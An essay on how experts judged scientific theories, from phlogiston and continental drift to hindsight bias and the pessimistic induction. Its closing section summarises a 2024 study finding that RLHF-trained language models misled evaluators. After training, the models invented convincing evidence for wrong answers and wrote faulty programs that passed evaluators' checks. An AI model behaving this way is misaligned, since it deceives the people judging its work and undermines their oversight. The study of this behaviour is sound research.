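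In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Thagard's account of the evidence suggests this was quick by medical standards. The panel met twelve years after the first culture, but only six years after the Perth trial appeared and one year after the Austrian one. By comparison, the British navy took more than forty years to supply its sailors with citrus fruit after James Lind published his scurvy experiment in 1753.

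A few researchers still disagree. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* (2026) argues that the bacteria are associated with ulcers but don't cause them, and cites earlier work suggesting that the bacteria only stop ulcers from healing. Most infected people never get an ulcer, so other causes must matter too. But antibiotics can prevent ulcers from returning, so the infection is not merely associated with them.

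### The demand for a mechanism

In all three cases, critics asked how the proposed cause could work. Nobody knew of a force that could move a continent, a trace of matter seemed too little to kill, and stomach acid seemed certain to destroy bacteria. Researchers later found that *H. pylori* produces ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

A missing mechanism is a reason to give a theory a lower starting probability. Two specialists can then agree that the evidence multiplies the theory's odds by 20 and still reach different conclusions:

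- one who starts at odds of 1 to 4 reaches 20 to 4, a probability of 83%
- one who starts at odds of 1 to 99 reaches 20 to 99, a probability of 17%

This may be why microbiologists, who were used to bacteria living in unlikely places, took Marshall seriously sooner than stomach specialists did.

Other evidence can make up for a missing mechanism, however. Geologists accepted plate tectonics while they were still arguing about what drives the plates. And a convincing mechanism does not guarantee that a theory is right, as the heart-rhythm drugs showed. Jeffreys had a stronger objection than a missing mechanism, because he calculated that Wegener's forces could not move the continents. But his calculation ruled out only those forces. Opponents who thought it ruled out drift were assuming that nobody would think of another force that could.

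### The price of a stricter standard

Suppose that experts consider 100 new theories, of which 20 are right. They can demand moderate evidence or strong evidence before accepting one. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the two errors are connected:

| | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right theories accepted | 18 | 10 |
| Right theories rejected or delayed | 2 | 10 |
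| Wrong theories accepted | 24 | 4 |
| Wrong theories rejected | 56 | 76 |

The stricter standard prevents 20 false acceptances but causes 8 more false rejections. It is worth adopting if the average false acceptance does more than 40% (8/20) as much harm as the average false rejection. Accepted theories also become more trustworthy, since 10 of 14 are right instead of 18 of 42.

The result depends on what share of theories are right to begin with. If only 2 in 100 were right, the same strict standard would accept one right theory and about five wrong ones. This supports Reid's caution about grand theories of the Earth. People mostly remember the dissenters who turned out to be right, which makes right theories seem more common among rejected ones than they are.

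Experts can also set different standards for believing a theory and for acting on it. Wegener's opponents lost little by waiting, since few decisions in the 1920s depended on whether continents move. Waiting did more harm to ulcer patients, many of whom relapsed for years and some of whom had unnecessary surgery. But antibiotics have side effects, and doctors could run a trial within a few years. Chlorine washing cost almost nothing and at worst irritated the hands. Even a doctor in 1848 who gave Semmelweis a one-in-ten chance of being right should have washed with chlorine while waiting for better data.

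## What ended the wrong theories

American regulators acted within days of learning that two heart-rhythm drugs were killing patients, whereas the Soviet state protected Lysenko's theories for almost thirty years after field trials had contradicted them. The table gives the dates of the evidence and the response for the main cases. These dates are approximate because experts change their minds gradually and historians disagree about when the evidence against a theory became strong. The last two rows cover the beliefs that Wegener and Marshall opposed, since experts who reject a correct theory usually hold a wrong one.

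| Theory or treatment | Widely accepted | Strong contrary evidence | Given up | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | By 1766 | 1783–1785 | 1790s | Lavoisier's oxygen theory |
| Caloric | 1780s | 1840s | About 1850 | Heat as a form of energy |
| Stationary ether | By the 1830s | 1887 | Gradually after 1905 | Relativity |
| Vortex atom | 1870s, mainly in Britain | 1883 | About 1890 | Nothing at first, then electron theories |
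| Focal surgery for mental illness | About 1920 | 1922 | 1930s | Psychoanalysis and lobotomy |
| Lobotomy | 1940s | 1958 | From 1954 | Chlorpromazine |
| Rhythm drugs after a heart attack | 1980s | 1989 | 1989 | No new treatment |
| Psychoanalysis as psychiatry's main theory | 1940s | No agreed date | About 1980 | Diagnosis by symptoms |
| Eugenics | 1910s | 1913–1925 | 1940s–1970s | No rival theory |
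| Lysenko's biology | 1948, by decree | 1936 | 1964–1965 | The genetics he had suppressed |
| Fixed continents | 19th century | 1966 | About 1968 | Plate tectonics |
| Acid as the main cause of ulcers | By the 1950s | 1988 | After 1994 | Infection, treated with antibiotics |

The strength of the evidence does not explain these delays. Konstantinov's wheat trials were thorough, but he had no power to act on the results. In the heart trial, an independent board could stop the drugs, and a regulator could warn every doctor in the country. Doctors were already giving up lobotomy when the best evidence against it appeared.

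### Tests, rivals, exhaustion and politics

Only two of the theories, the one behind the heart rhythm drugs and the one that continents are fixed, were abandoned mainly because of a decisive test. In both cases, researchers had worked out beforehand what each possible result would mean, which made the result hard for the theory's defenders to reinterpret.

Accumulated evidence ended the acid theory of ulcers and, outside psychiatry, the general theory of focal infection. Defenders could point to a weakness in each study, but the weaknesses differed, and eventually it was easier to believe the results than to find a separate excuse for each one.

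Scientists gave up phlogiston, caloric and the ether mainly because better theories became available. Rumford's cannon-boring experiment had counted against caloric for half a century, but physicists needed caloric for their calculations until Clausius showed how to do without it. Historians disagree about how much experiments contributed. Chang thinks chemists abandoned phlogiston too early, while Blumenthal and Ladyman think the evidence against it had become overwhelming. The historian Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that the Michelson-Morley experiment had played little part in Einstein's thinking, although textbooks often say that it refuted the ether and so led him to relativity.

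A treatment can also lose to a rival without anyone learning whether it worked, as lobotomy did to chlorpromazine. The rival need not be better, since psychiatrists moved on from pulling teeth to psychoanalysis and lobotomy before anyone had properly tested either replacement. Psychoanalysis later lost its central place to drugs, shorter therapies and a new system of diagnosis. It fits this group only loosely, because its replacements competed with it for patients and funding more than they offered another explanation of neurosis.

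The vortex atom is the clearest case of a theory that people abandoned because it was making no progress. *The Vortex Atom* records that as early as 1873 Maxwell complained that nobody but Kelvin was working on it, and asked, "Has the multiplication of symbols put a stop to the development of ideas?"

Political change ended Lysenko's control of Soviet biology. It probably also did more than genetics to end eugenics, as Paul argues, though Kevles and Roll-Hansen give genetics more credit. None of the theories ended mainly because a critic found a flaw in the reasoning.

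### Duhem's problem

Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions helps explain why decisive tests are rare. A theory yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone is not enough to determine which.

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers blamed an auxiliary assumption rather than Newton's theory for a planet's unexpected motion, and they were right only the first time. When Uranus did not move as the theory required, Urbain Le Verrier dropped the assumption that every planet was known and calculated where an unknown one must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury also departed slightly from its predicted orbit, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, possibly a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers searched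 for decades and found nothing. Newton's theory was at fault, as Einstein showed in 1915 when his own theory of gravitation gave the correct orbit.

Probabilities show how two reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions from the same failure. Suppose one specialist is 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the auxiliary assumption, and another has these figures the other way round. Both treat the two as independent, and think the failure equally likely whether the theory, the assumption or both are false. For the first specialist, the possibilities that remain are:

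- theory true, assumption false: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- theory false, assumption true: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- both false: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

These add up to 0.46, so the theory now has a probability of 0.36/0.46, or 78%. The same calculation for the second specialist gives 13%.

| | Theory, before | Theory, after | Assumption, before | Assumption, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 90% | 78% | 60% | 13% |
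| Second specialist | 60% | 13% | 90% | 78% |

Cotton was sure that infection caused insanity and less sure that his surgeons had found all of it, so when a patient did not recover, he concluded that they had missed some.

Duhem thought that scientists settle such disputes by what he called good sense, a trained judgement that no rule can replace. He admitted that good sense may take a long time to prevail, and he offered no way to tell in advance whose judgement was good. In practice, scientists have made progress by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. Chemists checked whether pure calces gave off the fixed air that Kirwan's theory required, and Rayleigh and Brace looked for side effects of the contraction that was supposed to save the ether theory.

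### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may revise a theory to protect it from failed predictions, and asked when such revisions stop being respectable. He proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a "hard core" of central claims and change a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to novel predictions and some of these succeed, and degenerating if they only account for failed predictions afterwards.

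By this standard, the proposal that Neptune existed was a progressive repair, because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. Priestley's suggestion that the missing acid had escaped was degenerate, and so was Cotton's appeal to undiscovered infections. The proposal that bodies contract as they move through the ether is harder to classify. Many writers treat it as a standard example of a bad repair, but Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, argued in 1973 that it was respectable because Lorentz could derive it from an assumption about the forces between molecules.

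Lakatos knew that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that all atoms consist of hydrogen, which meant that every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and better measurements made the problem worse. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos therefore allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend replied that without a time limit, this standard could not rule anything out.

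Supporters of the vortex atom asked for patience. Kragh quotes Tait's estimate that the mathematics might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. The American physicist Silas Holman insisted on judging the theory by what it had accomplished, not by what it had yet to do. But by the 1880s the theory did poorly even by that standard, because it had produced few results that physicists couldn't also get from another theory.

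The same scoring would have counted against continental drift in the 1930s. Holmes's theory of mantle currents led to no successful new prediction for thirty years, yet he was largely right. Lakatos's standard therefore measures how well a programme is doing, which helps people decide what to work on or fund, but it can't establish whether the central claim is true.

Philosophers have not found a better rule by studying history either. Kragh describes a 1980s project that compared proposed rules of scientific change with sixteen historical cases. He thinks it established only trivial points, partly because other cases would have given other results. The philosopher Larry Laudan thought everyone could agree that it was irrational to believe in particles of light after 1840. Kragh replies that the interesting question is whether that belief was rational in the late 1820s, when physicists still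 had to choose.

### Whether opponents convert or die

Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. His own experience is a poor example of this. He was recalling the resistance to his early work on heat, but physicists accepted that work within little more than ten years. One prominent opponent, Wilhelm Ostwald, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win people over, was fourteen years older.

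David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim in 1978 by using British scientists' writings to find out when they accepted evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among the large majority who accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so, but the few who still held out were on average almost ten years older. Hektoen International, which puts the number of scientists at 78, slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence. The study also looked only at whether scientists accepted that species evolve. Many biologists who accepted this still doubted for decades that natural selection was the main cause.

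Older scientists are sometimes the first to accept a new theory. Peter Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, when most of them came to accept that continents move. Those who accepted the idea by 1963, when doing so could still damage a career, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists became more likely than older ones to accept it only after 1966, when the evidence had made doing so safe. The chemical revolution followed a similar pattern. Lavoisier's earliest followers were middle-aged men close to him, and younger chemists became more likely than older ones to adopt his theory only after 1785.

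The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier concludes that the great majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good, and that Priestley was an exception. Most of the cases support his claim that scientists change their minds. Kirwan and Berthollet changed sides, and geologists changed sides within about two years, far too quickly for the deaths of opponents to explain the shift. But Mercier's examples are all theories that won acceptance, so they cannot show how often established scientists kept a good idea from being heard.

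Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to measuring this. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that compares keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on the same subjects as each scientist's recent work. This gave 3,076 small subfields, which they compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

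After an eminent scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The additional papers came mostly from newcomers to the subfield and were unusually likely to be highly cited. The eminent scientists had apparently discouraged newcomers without actively blocking them. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US government medical research grants, and only three others edited journals.

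Azoulay and colleagues regard this as some support for Planck, but they measured publications rather than beliefs. The newcomers used newer ideas without necessarily contradicting the field's accepted views, and they wrote correspondingly less on other subjects. Deaths of older scientists had little effect, which fits badly with the idea that opponents of new theories are mostly old. The study covers only the life sciences, so its findings may not apply to physics, where newcomers may need access to expensive equipment.

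A study of 12.5 million scientists, published in *Science* in May 2026, found that researchers cite older work as they age. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month for each year they age. They also become less likely to write papers that later researchers cite instead of earlier work. Older reviewers seem to pass on the habit, because authors add older references between the preprint and the published paper. This is evidence about what scientists pay attention to, but a scientist who keeps citing old papers may still accept a new theory.

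Together these studies suggest that established scientists usually accept a new theory once the evidence is strong. Their influence does more harm earlier, when it can discourage people from collecting that evidence.

### When clear thinking came before experiment

Critics often found real faults in a theory without any new experiment. The table includes two criticisms that misled experts, because listing only successes would make criticism look more reliable than it was.

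| Critic | Argument | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds, 1883 | In a gas of thin vortex rings, sound would slow down as the gas got hotter | Supporters turned to other kinds of vortex |
| Kelvin, by about 1887 | Vortex rings are probably unstable | Kelvin gave up his own theory |
| Punnett, 1917 | Selection would take thousands of years to make a recessive trait very rare | Eugenicists promised less but kept the policy |
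| Morgan, 1925 | Pedigrees cannot separate heredity from upbringing | The movement's leaders carried on |
| Sobral Cid, 1930s | Moniz's fixed connections were mythology | Surgeons judged the operation by its reported results |
| Kolmogorov, 1940 | Ermolaeva's pea counts agreed with Mendel | Lysenko denied that mathematics was relevant |
| Popper, 1962 | Case histories could not decide between Freud and Adler | Analysts went on using them |
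| Levy, 1848 | Traces on the hands were too small to kill | Many doctors agreed, wrongly |
| Jeffreys, 1920s | Wegener's forces were far too weak | Geologists wrongly rejected drift altogether |

Mathematical reasoning alone exposed a definite error in the vortex atom, in the promise of quick results from eugenics and in Ermolaeva's attack on Mendel. Reynolds also needed a measurement, which physicists already had. Morgan and Popper showed only that the evidence gave little reason to believe the theories they criticized. Those theories could still have been true, so their defenders could accept the criticism and wait for better evidence.

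Few people heeded the sound criticisms, except for Kelvin's criticism of his own theory. The mistaken arguments of Levy and Jeffreys had more effect, probably because they agreed with what most experts already believed. A community that simply deferred to its critics would not have done much better, since Levy and Jeffreys reasoned carefully from what they knew and were still wrong.

Criticism was most useful when someone turned it into a test. Doubts about whether extra heartbeats cause sudden death were a good reason to run a trial that counted deaths, though they did not show that the rhythm drugs were useless or suggest that they were deadly. Kirby's doubts about Cotton also led to a controlled trial. Poisson was wrong about light, but he stated his objection precisely enough for Arago to check it.

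## Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias distorts the assessment of historical errors. Reynolds's objection to the vortex atom now looks decisive and Levy's objection to Semmelweis looks foolish, and people who know how these disputes ended will find it hard to judge how strong either argument seemed at the time. A separate problem is that historians and philosophers choose which errors to discuss, so even a perfect assessment of every case would not show how often experts go wrong.

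### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating that a particular outcome had occurred, which was true for only one of the groups. The average estimates for the Gurkha war were:

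| Outcome | Group that knew no outcome | Group that read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with 367 students, which gave 24 comparisons like these. In all 24, students who thought the outcome had happened judged it more likely. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled.

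The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. They had read in the passage that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact much more relevant than did students who thought the Gurkhas had won.

In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know the outcome. The third experiment, with 94 students, most resembles asking what past experts should have seen. The students had to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high.

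Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found a clear bias, averaging 0.60 standard deviations, among 890 people. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12 across their comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its result is worded almost identically to that of the Brazilian study, so the two may come from the same data.

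Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments. They again found hindsight bias, this time of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is therefore probably real, but its size varies too much to treat Fischhoff's figures as constants.

### How knowing the outcome changes the evidence

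Suppose that experts had good reason to give a theory a 30% chance of being wrong, or odds of 3 to 7. If the theory fails and hindsight leads people to double their estimate of those odds, they will put the chance of error at 6 to 7, or 46%. The experts will then seem to have ignored a nearly even chance of error, although they judged the evidence correctly.

Hindsight may do more damage by changing which facts seem relevant. Anyone who knows that encainide and flecainide killed patients will see the nine deaths in the small lorcainide trial as an obvious warning. In 1980 it was one small trial among many, and with enough trials, some will produce alarming results by chance. The researchers should still have taken the deaths more seriously, but the warning was less clear than it looks now.

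Ball defends some of the people who rejected correct ideas. When Max Planck suggested in 1900 that energy comes in small packets, or quanta, he regarded them as a mathematical convenience. No widely accepted evidence showed that quanta were fundamental until Einstein's work on the heat capacity of solids in 1907. Ball even excuses the cardinals who supposedly refused to look through Galileo's telescope, because the instrument was new and hard to use, and nobody could be sure that it did not create illusions.

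Fischhoff acknowledges that an outcome can teach people something about its causes. Doctors who learned in 1989 that heart rhythm drugs could kill had good reason to look again at the earlier trials. They would show hindsight bias if they assumed that doctors in 1980 could have read those trials the same way.

Hindsight bias is hard to correct. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Historians can reconstruct those perspectives from documents written before the outcome. Cavendish's statement in 1784 that experiments could hardly decide between phlogiston and oxygen is better evidence of how the dispute looked at the time than any later account. But a single document can mislead, because nearly every theory has critics and a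 historian who knows the outcome can quote the ones who were right.

### Which errors and dissenters people remember

Memory distorts the record of dissent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 scientists reject an accepted theory in their field and 5 of them are right. Historians write about all 5, but only 2 of the 95 who were wrong. People have then heard of 7 dissenters, 5 of whom were right, so dissenters appear to be right 71% of the time when the true figure is 5%.

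Dissenters with wrong theories can also make correct predictions by luck. In 1950 the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus had been expelled from Jupiter within human memory and must still be hot. Venus is extremely hot, but this is because its atmosphere traps heat, not because it was recently expelled from Jupiter. If astronomers had later accepted some part of his theory, this prediction would probably be a famous example of evidence that experts ignored.

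The choice of cases also distorts the record of accepted theories. Phlogiston and lobotomy are well known partly because they went wrong. Theories that experts accepted early and later confirmed by testing make duller stories. Many chemists and physicists believed in atoms for decades before anyone could demonstrate them convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes how Jean Perrin's experiments and Einstein's theory of the random motion of small particles won over leading sceptics in the early twentieth century. A list of scientific errors leaves out cases like this, where the early believers were right.

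Kragh warns that scientists who look to the past for guidance often rely on "arbitrary selections from a folk version of history". He objects to both the choice of cases and the way people retell them. The popular story of Semmelweis is one such retelling.

Careful scholarship improves the account of each case but does not solve the problem of how cases are selected. In 1988 Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan published sixteen case studies, ranging from the Copernican revolution to the unification of two of the forces of particle physics. Among other rules, they tested whether scientists judge a theory by its ability to solve problems it was not invented to solve. Kragh found the analyses interesting but called the choice of cases rather arbitrary.

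Some scientists have drawn a stronger conclusion. Kragh quotes the astrophysicist Thomas Gold, who wrote in 1956 that analogies from the history of science are no better a guide than past games of roulette. Kragh thinks this goes too far, and he is right. One well-documented case can show that a certain kind of error happens, and often how it happened, though a representative sample is needed to show how common it is.

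### Laudan's pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories will probably fail because past ones did, depends on such a sample. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful but false, including phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He claimed that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities scientists still believe in, he could find half a dozen whose entities they have rejected.

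The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks where this ratio of six to one comes from. Checking it requires deciding what counts as one theory and how successful a theory must be to be included. Laudan's list has separate entries for the optical ether and the electromagnetic ether, which someone else might count as one theory. The Encyclopedia also objects that the induction ignores the evidence for present theories. Medieval doctors had much weaker evidence for the theory of the four humours than doctors now have for the germ theory of disease.

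People have used selected examples to argue for optimism as well. In Paris in the 1890s, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with cases in which scientists had been too pessimistic. In 1823, for example, two chemists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood, but others isolated it, as haemoglobin, within forty years. Either man could have added more examples without settling the dispute.

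Stathis Psillos reads Laudan's argument more modestly, as an attempt to show only that success is no reason to think present theories true, since false theories have also succeeded. He does not read it as a prediction that present theories are false. He replies, as he does for caloric, that the parts that made past theories successful were approximately true and have survived.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford replies that this match proves little. Realists such as Psillos use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two answers are bound to agree. Fischhoff's complaint about hindsight is much the same. Psillos answers that a historian can identify the source of a success without knowing what replaced the theory. This is possible when someone has written out the derivation, as Laplace did for the speed of sound, but it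 is much harder for a looser theory such as phlogiston.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time as well as the accepted one did. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity by Darwin, Galton and August Weismann. If scientists today are no better at imagining alternatives, some of their theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

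The risk of overlooking a good alternative is most worrying when experts accept a theory because they have eliminated every other explanation they know, as Kelvin did when he defended the vortex atom. It matters less when scientists have direct evidence, such as a photograph of a bacterium. Stanford chose his examples, so they show that brilliant scientists can overlook a good alternative but not how often they do.

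### The base-rate reply

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's inference fails even if his historical evidence is correct. A list of successful false theories leaves out unsuccessful false theories, and without them nobody can tell how well success separates true theories from false ones.

Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are true. All 10 succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones:

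990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Suppose 10 of 1,000 theories are true, and all the true theories and 5% of the false ones succeed. About 50 false theories then succeed, or five for every true one. This is close to Laudan's ratio and gives a historian enough examples to fill a book. Success is still good evidence of truth, because 95% of the false theories fail. It raises a theory's chance of being true from 1% to 17% (10/59.5).

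This answers the claim that success means nothing, but it does not show that successful theories are probably true, since 83% of them in this example are false. The result depends on the base rate, meaning the share of true theories among all those proposed:

| True theories per 1,000 | Successful and true | Successful and false | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
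| 100 | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

To trust present theories on these grounds, someone would have to show that scientists now propose a larger share of true theories than earlier scientists did, or that they test theories more strictly. Nobody knows the base rate for any period. The 5% is just as hard to measure, because most false theories that failed left little trace.

False theories should also succeed more often where no decisive test exists, since success then means little more than fitting the known facts and persuading experts. If 30% of false theories succeeded, then even if 100 in every 1,000 theories were true and all of those succeeded, only 100 of the 370 successful theories, or 27%, would be true.

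### Fahrbach on the growth of science

Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that Laudan's examples are too old. The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If it doubles every 20 years, the last 40 years contain

1 − 1/2² = 75%

of all the papers ever published. Fahrbach, writing around 2010, estimates that scientists had done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. They gave up every theory on Laudan's list before then, during the first 5% of the work. He finds practically no failures since the mid-twentieth century among the most successful theories, such as evolution and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases.

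This is a strong reply on behalf of those theories, which have survived an enormous number of tests. But Fahrbach admits that he judges intuitively which theories are the most successful, and hindsight can influence that choice. A physicist in 1890 would certainly have listed Newton's mechanics among them, whereas a theory that fails today soon disappears from such lists.

Fahrbach's reply also gives little support to theories that experts accept before a decisive test, because these have not passed the many tests he relies on. The acid theory of ulcers and the use of hormones to prevent heart disease both failed well after 1950. Fahrbach accepts that there were many refutations in this period and that a version of the pessimistic induction may still apply to less successful fields, such as clinical studies.

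### Mizrahi's random sample and Vickers's test

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued that if the pessimistic induction is a generalisation about scientific theories, its supporters should sample theories at random instead of choosing striking failures. He took random samples from reference works and found that scientists still accepted most of the sampled theories. His method is fairer than Laudan's list, but reference works are also biased, because editors have more reason to include a theory that scientists still use than one that failed a century ago.

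Peter Vickers studies false theories that made impressive predictions. *The misleading evidence that fooled scientists for decades* (Vickers, 2018) describes how Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted in 1811 that human embryos would have gill slits. Meckel believed that humans, as the most perfect animals, pass through the forms of less perfect ones, such as fish, as they develop. In 1827 researchers found gill-like slits in the necks of embryos, but the likeness almost certainly comes from an ancestor that humans share with fish.

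Vickers's most dramatic example is the equation Arnold Sommerfeld derived in 1916 for the detailed pattern of colours in hydrogen's light. Sommerfeld assumed that electrons travel round the nucleus in elliptical orbits. They do not, but Paul Dirac derived exactly the same equation from modern quantum mechanics in 1928. Even a precise novel prediction can therefore succeed for the wrong reasons. Vickers thinks such cases are rare, which implies that few false theories succeed in this way, but he does not count the false theories that failed.

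In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Vickers proposes that people can rely on a scientific claim to last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, provided that they form a large, international and diverse community. Lobotomy and psychoanalysis would have failed this standard. The ether is a harder case because most nineteenth-century physicists thought it indispensable, though they were a small and mostly European group. The standard helps in deciding what to teach or which public warnings to believe. It helps less with theories that still await a decisive test, because experts seldom agree so firmly on them, and it does not distinguish contested theories that are probably right from those that are probably wrong.

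### Surveys that chose their cases by rule

Medical researchers and psychologists have avoided some of these problems by choosing cases by a fixed rule. In 2005 John Ioannidis examined 49 clinical studies, each cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported that a treatment worked. Later studies that were at least as large or as well controlled contradicted 16% of the 45, found weaker effects for another 16%, and confirmed 44%. Nobody had properly retested the rest.

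Ioannidis's figures come from famous studies, which may have become famous because their results were unusually striking. Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. Six studies are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference fits the history of hormone therapy.

Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it and 79 (22%) were inconclusive. These percentages cover only practices that somebody thought worth testing and whose results a leading journal published, so they do not imply that 40% of all medical practices are wrong. Researchers have little reason to test practices with obvious benefits, such as setting broken legs,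 and a surprising result may be easier to publish. Still, the review shows that doctors had adopted many practices on evidence that a good trial could overturn.

In 2015 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. Ninety-seven of the original studies had found statistically significant effects, but only 36% of the attempts to repeat those 97 did. The effects in the repeat studies were on average about half as large as in the originals.

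The 36% is a share of individual published results, most of which psychologists probably never accepted as settled. Some of the repeated studies may also have failed by chance or because conditions differed. The figure is therefore a reason to be cautious about trusting a single paper, but it doesn't measure the share of psychological theories that are true.

In all three surveys, researchers already had a way to test the claims, so the surveys measure how often weaker evidence misleads people when better evidence can be obtained. They don't measure how reliable experts are when they have no decisive test.

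### What a fair estimate would need

To estimate how reliably experts judge theories before decisive tests exist, researchers would need a list of theories chosen without regard to how they turned out. They could take leading textbooks from 1900, 1930 and 1960 and record every theory presented as established that nobody could yet test decisively. To measure false rejections as well, they would need the theories that those textbooks, or journals from the same years, dismissed.

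Researchers would have to find out from documents of the time how many experts accepted each theory and how confident they were. Other people, working separately, would decide what later tests showed. This would limit hindsight bias, because nobody could adjust the record of what experts believed to fit the outcome.

Some theories would never have had a decisive test, and leaving them out could bias the result. If 30 theories out of 100 proved wrong, 40 proved right and 30 are still untested, the error rate is somewhere between 30% and 60%. Small samples would add more uncertainty. With 50 tested theories and an error rate of 40%, the margin of sampling error would be about 14 percentage points either way, and wider within any single science.

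The error rate would also have to be compared with how confident the experts said they were. Experts who gave each theory a 70% chance of being right, and were wrong about 30% of them, would have judged their evidence well, but the same error rate would be a reason to distrust experts who said they were certain.

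## Experiments on experts checking AI-written research

Experiments avoid some problems of historical cases because researchers can choose the material before anyone judges it and count every mistake. Since 2024, several teams have studied how well people judge AI-written answers, programs, research ideas and papers. Mathematicians have also had to check hundreds of AI-written proofs, although nobody planned that as an experiment.

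### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot.

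The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own tests.

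The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators tried. In the first task, evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. That is too little time to read it, so the task is better evidence about hurried readers than about experts.

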